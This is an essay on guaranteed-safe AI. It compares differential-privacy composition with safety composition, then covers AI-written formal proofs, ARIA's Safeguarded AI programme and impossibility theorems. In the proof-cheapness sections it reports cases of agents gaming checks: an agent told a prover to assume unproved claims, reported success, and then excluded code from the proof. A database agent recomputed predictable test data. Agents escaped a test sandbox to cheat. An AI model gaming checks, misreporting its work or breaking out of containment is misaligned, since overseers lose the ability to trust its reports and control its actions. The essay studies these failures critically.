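This lets people reuse a single private release without weakening its guarantee. Google used VaultGemma's whole ε of 2 in training. The model can answer a billion prompts, and users can feed its answers into other programs, but ε stays at 2 because none of this uses the training data again.

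### Adding up privacy losses

Querying the same data repeatedly weakens privacy. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who pays for health care and can see how many employees have cancer. The employer can't identify anyone from the count alone. But if the count goes up by one on the day someone joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee has cancer. Adding fresh noise to each count also makes the difference between two counts noisy, and composition limits what the employer can learn from both.

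Suppose a hospital runs k mechanisms on the same data, each with its own independent noise and its own ε. The probability of a whole list of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so

Pr[M(x) = (y₁, …, y_k)] / Pr[M(x′) = (y₁, …, y_k)] ≤ e^ε₁ · … · e^ε_k = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k).

The epsilons of repeated queries add up. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 the total is 10, so the answers could raise the odds of a guess about a patient's record by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Someone who was 1% sure of the guess at the start could in principle end up 99.6% sure.

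Steinke shows that this bound, basic composition, is the best possible for pure ε-differential privacy. But the worst case is extremely rare. If all 100 queries are counts that include the patient, the evidence reaches its maximum only when all 100 noise values are positive, which has a chance of about one in 10^30. Usually some answers are more likely if the patient is in the data and others are more likely if she isn't, so the evidence partly cancels. The total behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

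The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this by accepting a small extra allowance, δ′. For k queries that each satisfy ε-differential privacy, the total is

ε·√(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The square-root term covers the random variation, and the other term covers a slow drift towards the truth. With 100 queries, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^−5, this gives 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85. The factor falls from 22,000 to about 350.

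With fewer than 29 such queries, plain addition gives the smaller total, and publishers can use whichever total is lower. The 5.9 figure can also be tightened. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) finds that, for mechanisms with ε = 0.005, the advanced theorem gives totals 30–40% above the optimum. A similar margin here would put the optimal total between about 4.2 and 4.5.

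The theorem still holds if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, or if the queries go to organisations unaware of each other. Suppose 10,000 companies hold data about the same man, and each analyses it with ε = 1/801. Adding the values gives a total ε of 12.5, but the advanced composition theorem gives about 1, with a δ′ of one in 80 trillion.

Publishers can therefore set a privacy budget and stop releasing results when the total privacy loss reaches it. For instance, a hospital using basic composition would raise the scale of the noise on each count from 10 to 1,000 to keep the total for 100 counts at 0.1. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal trace this practice of tracking the total to an old attack called a tracker, which extracts a secret through a series of targeted queries. Researchers learned from it to judge each new query in light of the earlier ones. Programs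 called privacy accountants now keep the running total.

### Harmless outputs and harmful uses

Safety has no general post-processing theorem. The privacy proof works because the definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so it already covers any function later applied to an output. A safety proof usually covers only the set of outputs that the specification permits, and somebody can turn a permitted output into something harmful.

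Suppose an AI system lists the pumps in a city's water supply that have no backup power. The list would help a saboteur as much as it would help a repair crew. A verifier that checks only the list can't distinguish these uses. It needs a world model that includes who will read the list and what they will do with it. This is why the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects of a system, including those that come about through other people.

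Near access-freeness and consensus sampling do survive post-processing, but if their reference models would give the saboteur the list too, the guarantee doesn't help.

The user may also be another AI system. Suppose one agent can read a company's private files but can't send messages, while another can send messages but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version that needs only three capabilities and a rule that two of them together produce the third. The idea is old, as Spera acknowledges, and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

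Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. If engineers have a complete list of the rules, a computer can quickly work out everything a group of agents could do together, but completing the list is difficult.

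Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents with individual proofs of safety can be unsafe as a group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells companies to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that failures in groups of agents often take time to develop, so testers should assemble the whole system and run it for many rounds. This advice is sensible, but it brings back the reliance on testing that guaranteed-safe AI was meant to reduce.

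### Proving each part safe on conditions

Two correct proofs can also rest on assumptions that fail when the systems are combined. Suppose a lorry follows a car, both at 72 km/h. The lorry takes half a second to react and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its designers prove that it is safe 12 metres behind the car, assuming the car never brakes harder than the lorry can. The car's designers prove that it can stop safely for a pedestrian by braking at 8 m/s², assuming anything behind it has left enough room.

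A child steps into the road, and the car stops in 25 metres. The lorry needs 50 metres to stop but has only 37, so it hits the car. Each vehicle's proof relied on an assumption that the other vehicle violated.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, introduced by Amir Pnueli, is designed to catch this. Engineers prove that each part behaves safely as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions, then check that the other parts guarantee those conditions. Here they could base the lorry's proof on a car that brakes at up to 8, which requires the lorry to keep 25 metres back. The car's guaranteed braking limit then satisfies the lorry's assumption, and the lorry's distance satisfies the car's.

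Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, state the method for any machine that has an internal state s, receives an input i and moves to a new state u(s, i). Other machines can observe only v(s). Engineers choose a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about the inputs and a guarantee γ about what others observe. They then prove two things:

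φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

A machine in a safe state meets its guarantee, and it stays in a safe state if its input meets its assumption. To combine several machines, engineers check that the machines' guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, imply every machine's assumption. They also check that the machines' guarantees imply the guarantee they want for the whole system.

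This argument works forward in time, so it isn't circular, even though the lorry and the car each depend on the other's behaviour to stay safe. If both start in safe states, both meet their guarantees at that moment. Each therefore receives an input that meets its assumption, so both will be in safe states a moment later, and the same reasoning applies again.

Privacy guarantees are much easier to combine than safety guarantees. The 10,000 companies didn't need to know anything about each other, but the designers of the lorry and the car must compare their assumptions. They also need assumptions about pedestrians and cyclists, who give no guarantees about how they will behave.

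Whether guarantees survive combination often depends on how strongly the parts disturb each other. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system is stable. The function gives each state a number, a bit like energy, that is zero at the desired resting point. If this number falls except when disturbances push it up, the system stays near that point as long as the disturbances are small.

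Capucci and Myers extend assume-guarantee reasoning to Lyapunov functions, provided the parts have "enough slack". Suppose two controllers on an electricity grid react to each other. If each responds to a disturbance with one half as large, a disturbance of 1 shrinks to 1/2, then 1/4, and continues towards zero. But if each responds with one twice as large, the disturbance grows to 2, 4 and 8, even though either controller would be stable alone.

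Capucci and Myers, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, work out the mathematical structure and leave practical tools to later research. In a programme thesis for the agency, Ammann plans a library of such results to help engineers derive guarantees about whole systems from verified components.

### When a part has no contract

A component's contract states its assumptions and guarantees, and learned components often don't have one. For example, nobody can say exactly what a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images guarantees to the braking system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the task of verifying systems with such components as "compositional verification without compositional specifications".

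Their answer comes from a 2022 paper by their co-author Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, which proposes inferring the contracts automatically. A program divides the system into parts, by component or by stages in time, and works out the conditions that must hold where the parts meet. For a car that travels at 72 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², the contract might require the network to report anyone in the lane by the time the car is 35 metres away from them.

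The contract only states what the car needs, so someone still has to show that the network provides it. One option is to add sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two detectors fail independently, each at most once in n cases, they fail together at most once in n² cases. A camera and a laser scanner that each miss one person in 1,000 would then both miss the same person only once in a million. But heavy snow can blind both at once, and without independence the bound is only one in 1,000. Composition in differential privacy also uses independence, but there the designers create it by drawing fresh noise.

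*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) treats the AI system as a black box. It breaks a complicated scenario into simple ones, simulates these and combines the estimated probabilities of failure. Reusing the same simulations for many different combinations saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't close the gap between the simulations and the real world.

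### Risks that add up

Suppose a proof limits the risk of a harmful answer to one in 10,000 per prompt, as consensus sampling did in the example with five models. By the union bound, the risk of at least one harmful answer is at most the sum of the risks for each prompt, so after 100 prompts it is at most 1%. After 10,000 prompts it is at most 100%, which is true of every system. The actual risk could also be high. If each answer had a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 would be 63%.

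Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply to each prompt separately and that leaks can accumulate. In the same example, the bound limits the bad models to leaking fewer than seven bits per answer, but they could still leak a 67-bit card number over 11 answers. A service that handles a million prompts a day and wants to keep its yearly risk below 1% would need to limit the risk per prompt to about one in 36 billion.

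Differential privacy's guarantees also weaken with heavy use. After 1,000 queries at ε = 0.1, even the advanced composition theorem gives a total ε of about 26, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. Organisations sometimes renew the privacy budget instead of stopping when it runs out. Apple's ε of 2 for health data covers one day, which adds up to 730 over a year under basic composition.

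The union bound adds up the risks of separate actions much as basic composition adds up privacy losses, so the operator of an AI system could also set a budget and stop when it runs out. But a risk budget is harder to stay within. Evidence about a patient can point either way and partly cancel, whereas 9,999 good answers don't undo one that kills somebody. Also, only access to the data uses up a privacy budget, so publishing a noisy table uses the same amount whether ten people use it or ten million. An AI system that acts in the world can take a new risk with every action.

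The hospital also knows its ε because it chose the noise, while a developer usually has to estimate the risk per prompt. If the developer estimates one in 10,000 but the true risk is one in 1,000, a 1% risk budget runs out after ten prompts instead of 100.

Some safety proofs avoid this problem. If engineers prove that a machine never leaves its safe states, as in the two lines from Capucci and Myers, the risk is zero at each step and in total. But the chance that the world model is wrong still builds up, as in the (1 − ε)^n bound.

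### Short deployments

With the limited deployment periods that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, an AI system must pass verification again before it can continue.

Franco and Gershenson discuss a suitable definition, in which an agent is (ε, h)-safe if the probability that it makes a dangerous request within h steps is below ε, for tasks drawn from the expected mix of uses. That mix can change, and engineers can update it when they verify the agent again. They could also raise the assumed speed of pedestrians once scooters arrive, or check the contracts again after another company changes its lorry's software. The benefit comes from this new information, since running the same proof on the same world model would give the same answer.

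Verifying again doesn't cancel the risk already taken. A hundred periods with a 1% risk each have a combined bound of 100%, as the 10,000 prompts did. Someone who looks only at the current certificate will see 1%, much as an iPhone user who sees a daily ε of 2 may not think of the yearly total.

A system can also pass every short-term safety check while making a later disaster unavoidable. Suppose an AI system that runs an electricity grid must show each evening that it will cause no blackout in the next 24 hours. It meets demand by draining a reservoir that holds 30 days' supply. It passes the first 30 checks, but on the 31st evening the reservoir is empty, and nothing, including shutting the system down, can prevent a blackout.

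Engineers could prevent this by requiring the reservoir to be at least half full at the end of each day, though they would still have to know which reserves matter. Such a requirement applies assume-guarantee reasoning over time, because the guarantee at the end of one period must satisfy the assumptions of the next proof.

The system's actions can also have effects long after a short guarantee period ends. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that damages the liver after ten years, a proof that covers one week of advice still has to account for that damage.

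## What changes now that AI systems can write proofs?

Proofs about software used to take so much work that hardly anyone wrote them. The original proof for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now do much of this kind of work in hours or days. That removes one obstacle to guaranteed-safe AI, but it doesn't make it easier to model things like a pedestrian's behavior at a zebra crossing.

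### How cheap proofs have become

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a paper by an unreleased model on how fast anyone can multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which modern AI runs. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October, and the November paper states that no method can go lower. The proof relies on a seemingly unrelated task, checking a list for repeats. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a faster method would let someone compress many circuits for this task into one. The paper argues that so much compression is impossible.

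OpenAI also released a version in Lean, the language that de Medeiros and colleagues used for their privacy samplers. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the paper states a broader theorem. The computer has confirmed the limit only for those calculations, so the broader theorem still depends on the written argument. A person has to compare the two statements to notice the difference.

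Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then found that one of the proof's intermediate steps is a result about circuits that the field had been seeking since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this result. AI systems can now write proofs faster than people can read them, and according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Zamir told reporters it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the result.

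The volume of proofs is also new. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, and most of the results took about three hours of computing each. thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs. In September, Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It was about 13 million lines long, roughly a thousand times as long as the proofs behind the privacy samplers.

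Computer checking can fail. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Several companies now want to use the same methods on software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that this is significantly harder than mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first write down how a program should behave.

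*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such an attempt. Philipp supervised AI agents that wrote security software, including encryption and a secure messaging program, in a language designed for verification. An automatic prover checked 49,280 claims about the code. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that supervision costs 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but says this single comparison is only illustrative.

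Most of these proofs establish less than the word "verified" suggests. For FrodoKEM and all the communication protocols, they show that the program never crashes in certain ways or reads memory it shouldn't, but they don't show that it computes the right thing. Philipp proved correctness only for simpler components, such as the AES cipher.

Larger projects were still difficult in the summer. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects, each with several connected parts, and asked them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent fully solved 27. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, mostly because their specifications described how the parts had to work together.

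### Fewer implementation gaps

AI-written proofs help most with the implementation gap. Developers of privacy software have made mistakes with rounding, sensitivity and sampling that they could have caught by proving properties of the running code, but such proofs took too much work to write. Now a company could ask AI agents to prove the sensitivity of every sum in its library and to update the proofs whenever a programmer changes the code.

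However, the agents need supervision. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some claims about an encryption scheme, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, but the agent later excluded whole sections of code from the proof instead. No automatic rule could forbid such exclusions, because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof.

An agent could also exploit bugs in the prover. Many provers use another program, called a solver, to determine whether any input could break a claim. If the solver finds one, anyone can check it, but if it reports that none exists, there is no input to check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents built a system that accepts such a report only with a certificate that a small, verified checker approves. The work exposed errors in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

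Even a verified checker can have errors in parts of the program that its proof doesn't cover. In one test, Philipp swapped two commands at the end of the program, so that it printed "verified" for every certificate it should have rejected. The proof still held for the altered program because it covered the checking but not the printing of the verdict. The agents then extended the proof to cover the printing.

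Programmers still have to trust some software and hardware without proof. The proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* cover source code, and the compiler that turns it into machine code has no proof. Philipp tested whether secret data affected the encryption software's running time but didn't prove that it couldn't, so the software might have a timing leak like the one in privacy software. Engineers can specify what a compiler or a processor should do, so making proofs easier to produce can further reduce what programmers have to trust.

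### Some help with bad specifications

Philipp's agents also wrote a program for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. To create its encryption keys, the program had to combine several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still passed, because nobody had specified the order. The initial handshake between the two computers also succeeded, because it didn't depend on these keys. The mistake showed up only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used program by other developers.

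In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding step that was right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and standard test cases for the larger versions caught the error. Testing found these flaws because other people had already settled the right answers. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no equivalent of OpenSSH to be compared with.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation, which is checking whether it was the right system to build. Proof is a tool for verification, but it can also help a little with validation. Ye and colleagues let their agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the supposedly correct sample code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

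The method finds flaws when a specification contradicts itself or the sample code, but it can miss a specification that permits too much, because such a specification can still be consistent. For example, a rulebook that lets the car stop in front of an ambulance would pass, since many cars could obey it.

Making proofs easier to produce may still help here, because it lets people explore what a specification implies. The designers of the car could ask an agent to prove that the car never blocks an emergency vehicle. If the agent finds a counterexample instead, they learn that a rule is missing. This works only if a person or an AI system thinks to ask about emergency vehicles.

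Philipp's later system also stops agents from weakening a specification to make their work easier. It freezes the specification after a review so that the agents that write the code can't change it. But Philipp writes that "a wrong specification can be frozen."

### Little help with the truth of a world model

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at Berkeley asked to speed up a database. The agent made the database six times as fast and passed every test. Because the test data were predictable, its program recomputed them on each request instead of storing them.

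The database had a specification gap, because nobody had written down that it must store whatever users give it, and a modelling gap, because real users' data are unpredictable. Krentsel and colleagues argue, much as Smith did, that a machine-checked proof would have closed neither gap. They conclude that developers have to keep correcting the requirements and the model from experience.

AI systems that can write proofs make such corrections faster. Suppose a new electric scooter can reach 8 metres per second instead of 6. The car would have to approach the earlier crossing at about 7 km/h instead of 10. Someone would still have to notice the new scooters, but an agent might then have a new proof by the evening. Engineers could also request proofs under dozens of different assumptions to find out which ones matter, then send people to measure those. They could use more detailed models, with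 bad weather and several pedestrians at once.

The agents may also make the remaining gaps more dangerous. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the agents try out programs far faster than people do and often lack the background knowledge that experienced developers use to fill in what a specification omits, such as the fact that a database has to store data.

Nora Ammann writes in her thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people write and audit specs and assumptions, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

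### Why ARIA changed course

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 as a £59 million programme. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect. One track would develop the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results.

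In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning track shortly before applications for its main phase closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary AI development to soon produce many of the abilities the track was meant to create, and thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he said so, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

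Ammann's thesis followed in May 2026. It moves the £18 million intended for machine learning to the tools, so that teams of AI agents can use them to produce verified software and models. It also argues that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged", and Ammann still wants to build world models of electricity grids, supply chains and medical devices. Part of the money is for a common mathematical language for such models, including ones that combine known probabilities with Knightian uncertainty. Ammann says the programme is starting with cybersecurity because the need is urgent, as AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers, and because the potential there is unusually strong.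 Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI will soon change society.

In cybersecurity, a theorem can also be useful with only a small world model. A proof that a program never leaks a password needs a model of a computer, whereas a proof about a supply chain needs a model of factories, weather and people. Even if the programme's early results are impressive, they may therefore be weak evidence that the approach will work for supply chains.

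The programme's change of course shows that its leaders no longer expect a shortage of AI systems able to write proofs. Ammann leaves open how far AI systems will remain "reasonably steerable" through 2030. The programme's tools should let people use agents without trusting them blindly. But agents will also help draft the world models and specifications, and a proof checker cannot catch a well-hidden omission in those.

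### Systems with small world models

Some software guarantees are nearly as precise as differential privacy. They concern what a machine does with its inputs and hold for every input an attacker might send, so nobody has to predict what the attacker will send.

An operating-system kernel such as seL4 isolates programs on the same computer from each other. seL4's proof shows that the kernel's code does what a mathematical specification says, whatever those programs do. The 2009 version assumed that the compiler, start-up code, some hand-written low-level code and the hardware were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors. It still assumes that the processor works as described, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the chip or exploits a flaw in its design.

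HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles and hired people to attack them. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. In one test, the attackers started with control of a less important part of the helicopter's software and couldn't get from there to the flight controls. This is good evidence that properties proved about software can hold up against skilled attackers. The proofs didn't cover attacks that don't target the software, such as jamming the radio or faking satellite-navigation signals, and they applied only if nobody had tampered with the electronics.

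Dalrymple's leading idea for ARIA's first demonstration was a verified firewall. It would protect communications in power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once ran over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. Its central theorem might be that, for every possible sequence of messages, no message reaches a water system's pumps unless the rules permit it.

Such a proof would assume that the network has no other way in, such as a forgotten modem, and that its hardware delivers only what the firewall lets through. If the firewall recognises permitted senders by their cryptographic keys, it would also assume that attackers can't steal the keys or break the cryptography. The flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December show that this last assumption can fail without any change to the firewall. And an attacker who has taken over an engineer's computer can send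 a permitted message that opens the wrong valve.

Access control decides who may read or change what. Its strictest form, noninterference, requires that if two versions of a computer's memory differ only in a secret file, a user without permission sees exactly the same thing in both. If we treat the two versions as neighbouring datasets, this is the differential privacy inequality with ε = 0.

That setting would make a hospital's statistics useless, but access control can afford it because authorised users read the file directly.

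Researchers proved a form of noninterference for seL4 in 2013, but the proof doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from timing. Access-control proofs also depend on the processor enforcing permissions, but in 2018 researchers showed that many common processors could leak protected memory through side effects of their speed optimizations. Proofs about permissions also don't protect a file if its owner gives away the password.

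Guarantees like these could help contain AI systems. Krentsel and colleagues mention agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into working systems to cheat. A verified barrier around the test would have made this harder, if someone had configured it correctly. But it wouldn't make the agents' advice safe, because advice has to cross the barrier to be useful.

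### Claims that provably safe general AI is impossible

Even if proofs are becoming easier to produce, there might still be mathematical limits on what can be proved. Two recent papers argue that no general AI system can be guaranteed safe.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider systems that either answer a question or decline. They call a system safe if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. A system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

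The argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. In its simplest version, the AI system A always gives the same reply to the same question:

1. Write a program G that asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A says yes, G runs forever. If A says anything else, G stops immediately.
3. A "yes" would therefore be wrong, so a safe A never says it.
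4. It follows that G always stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can prove this in a few lines, but A can't say so.

A human has solved a problem that A can't, so A isn't AGI by this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that make random choices, to planning problems, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

The proof is correct, but its definitions of "safe" and "AGI" are far from what most people mean by those words. A system that accurately explains how to make a nerve agent counts as safe, because nothing in its explanation is false. A system that cures diseases and runs a power station isn't AGI if it declines to answer one puzzle about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result may not hold under looser definitions. For guaranteed-safe AI, the result means that a trustworthy verifier must sometimes decline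 to answer, as verifiers already do when they can't find a proof.

The second paper, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), defines AGI by its structure, as a system that can run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It defines a safety property as any condition on how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, as long as some programs meet the condition and others don't.

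The paper starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs by whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Restricting attention to finite machines helps only partly, because exhaustive search can check a single finite system, although this may take impossibly long, but no algorithm can settle the question for all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita then applies the theorem to programs that modify themselves. For certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe program will still be safe after its next rewrite. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

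The theorem doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Suppose a chess program rewrites itself every night, and a separate, fixed checker accepts the new version only with a proof that it never sends messages over the network. The program can keep improving its chess for years while every version satisfies the property. The checker may reject some harmless rewrites because nobody has found a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of arrangement and counts the lost rewrites as a sacrifice of generality. Losing them is a real drawback, but many people would gladly accept it.

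Another theorem in the paper covers verifiers with limited time. If a verifier tries a program on the inputs from 1 to 1,000, the program can behave well on all of them and badly on 1,001. If the verifier tries 2,000 inputs the next day, the program may have changed to misbehave on 2,001. For every time-limited verifier that accepts any program that behaves correctly on every input tested, there is a sequence of programs that all pass, though none of them is safe.

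The theorem covers only verifiers that judge a program by its behaviour on a finite list of inputs, so it is a limit on testing. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, nobody can test a program that doubles its input on every whole number, but a line of algebra proves that its output is always even.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had already answered an earlier argument from Rice's theorem. It points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers need to verify only the programs they build, which they can design to be easy to verify. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

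CSER adds that developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less reassuring than it was in 2021, because today's coding agents constantly write and run new programs. Developers would have to restrict these agents, for instance by letting them run only code that comes with a proof.

Differential privacy supports CSER's reply. Rice's theorem applies to differential privacy too, so no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is differentially private. The inventors of the Laplace mechanism could still prove that it is, because they chose a simple computation and didn't need a method for judging every other program.

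Nobody has found a comparably simple design for a general AI system. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, such as a network with billions of parameters. But people would first have to state a useful property that the network actually has.
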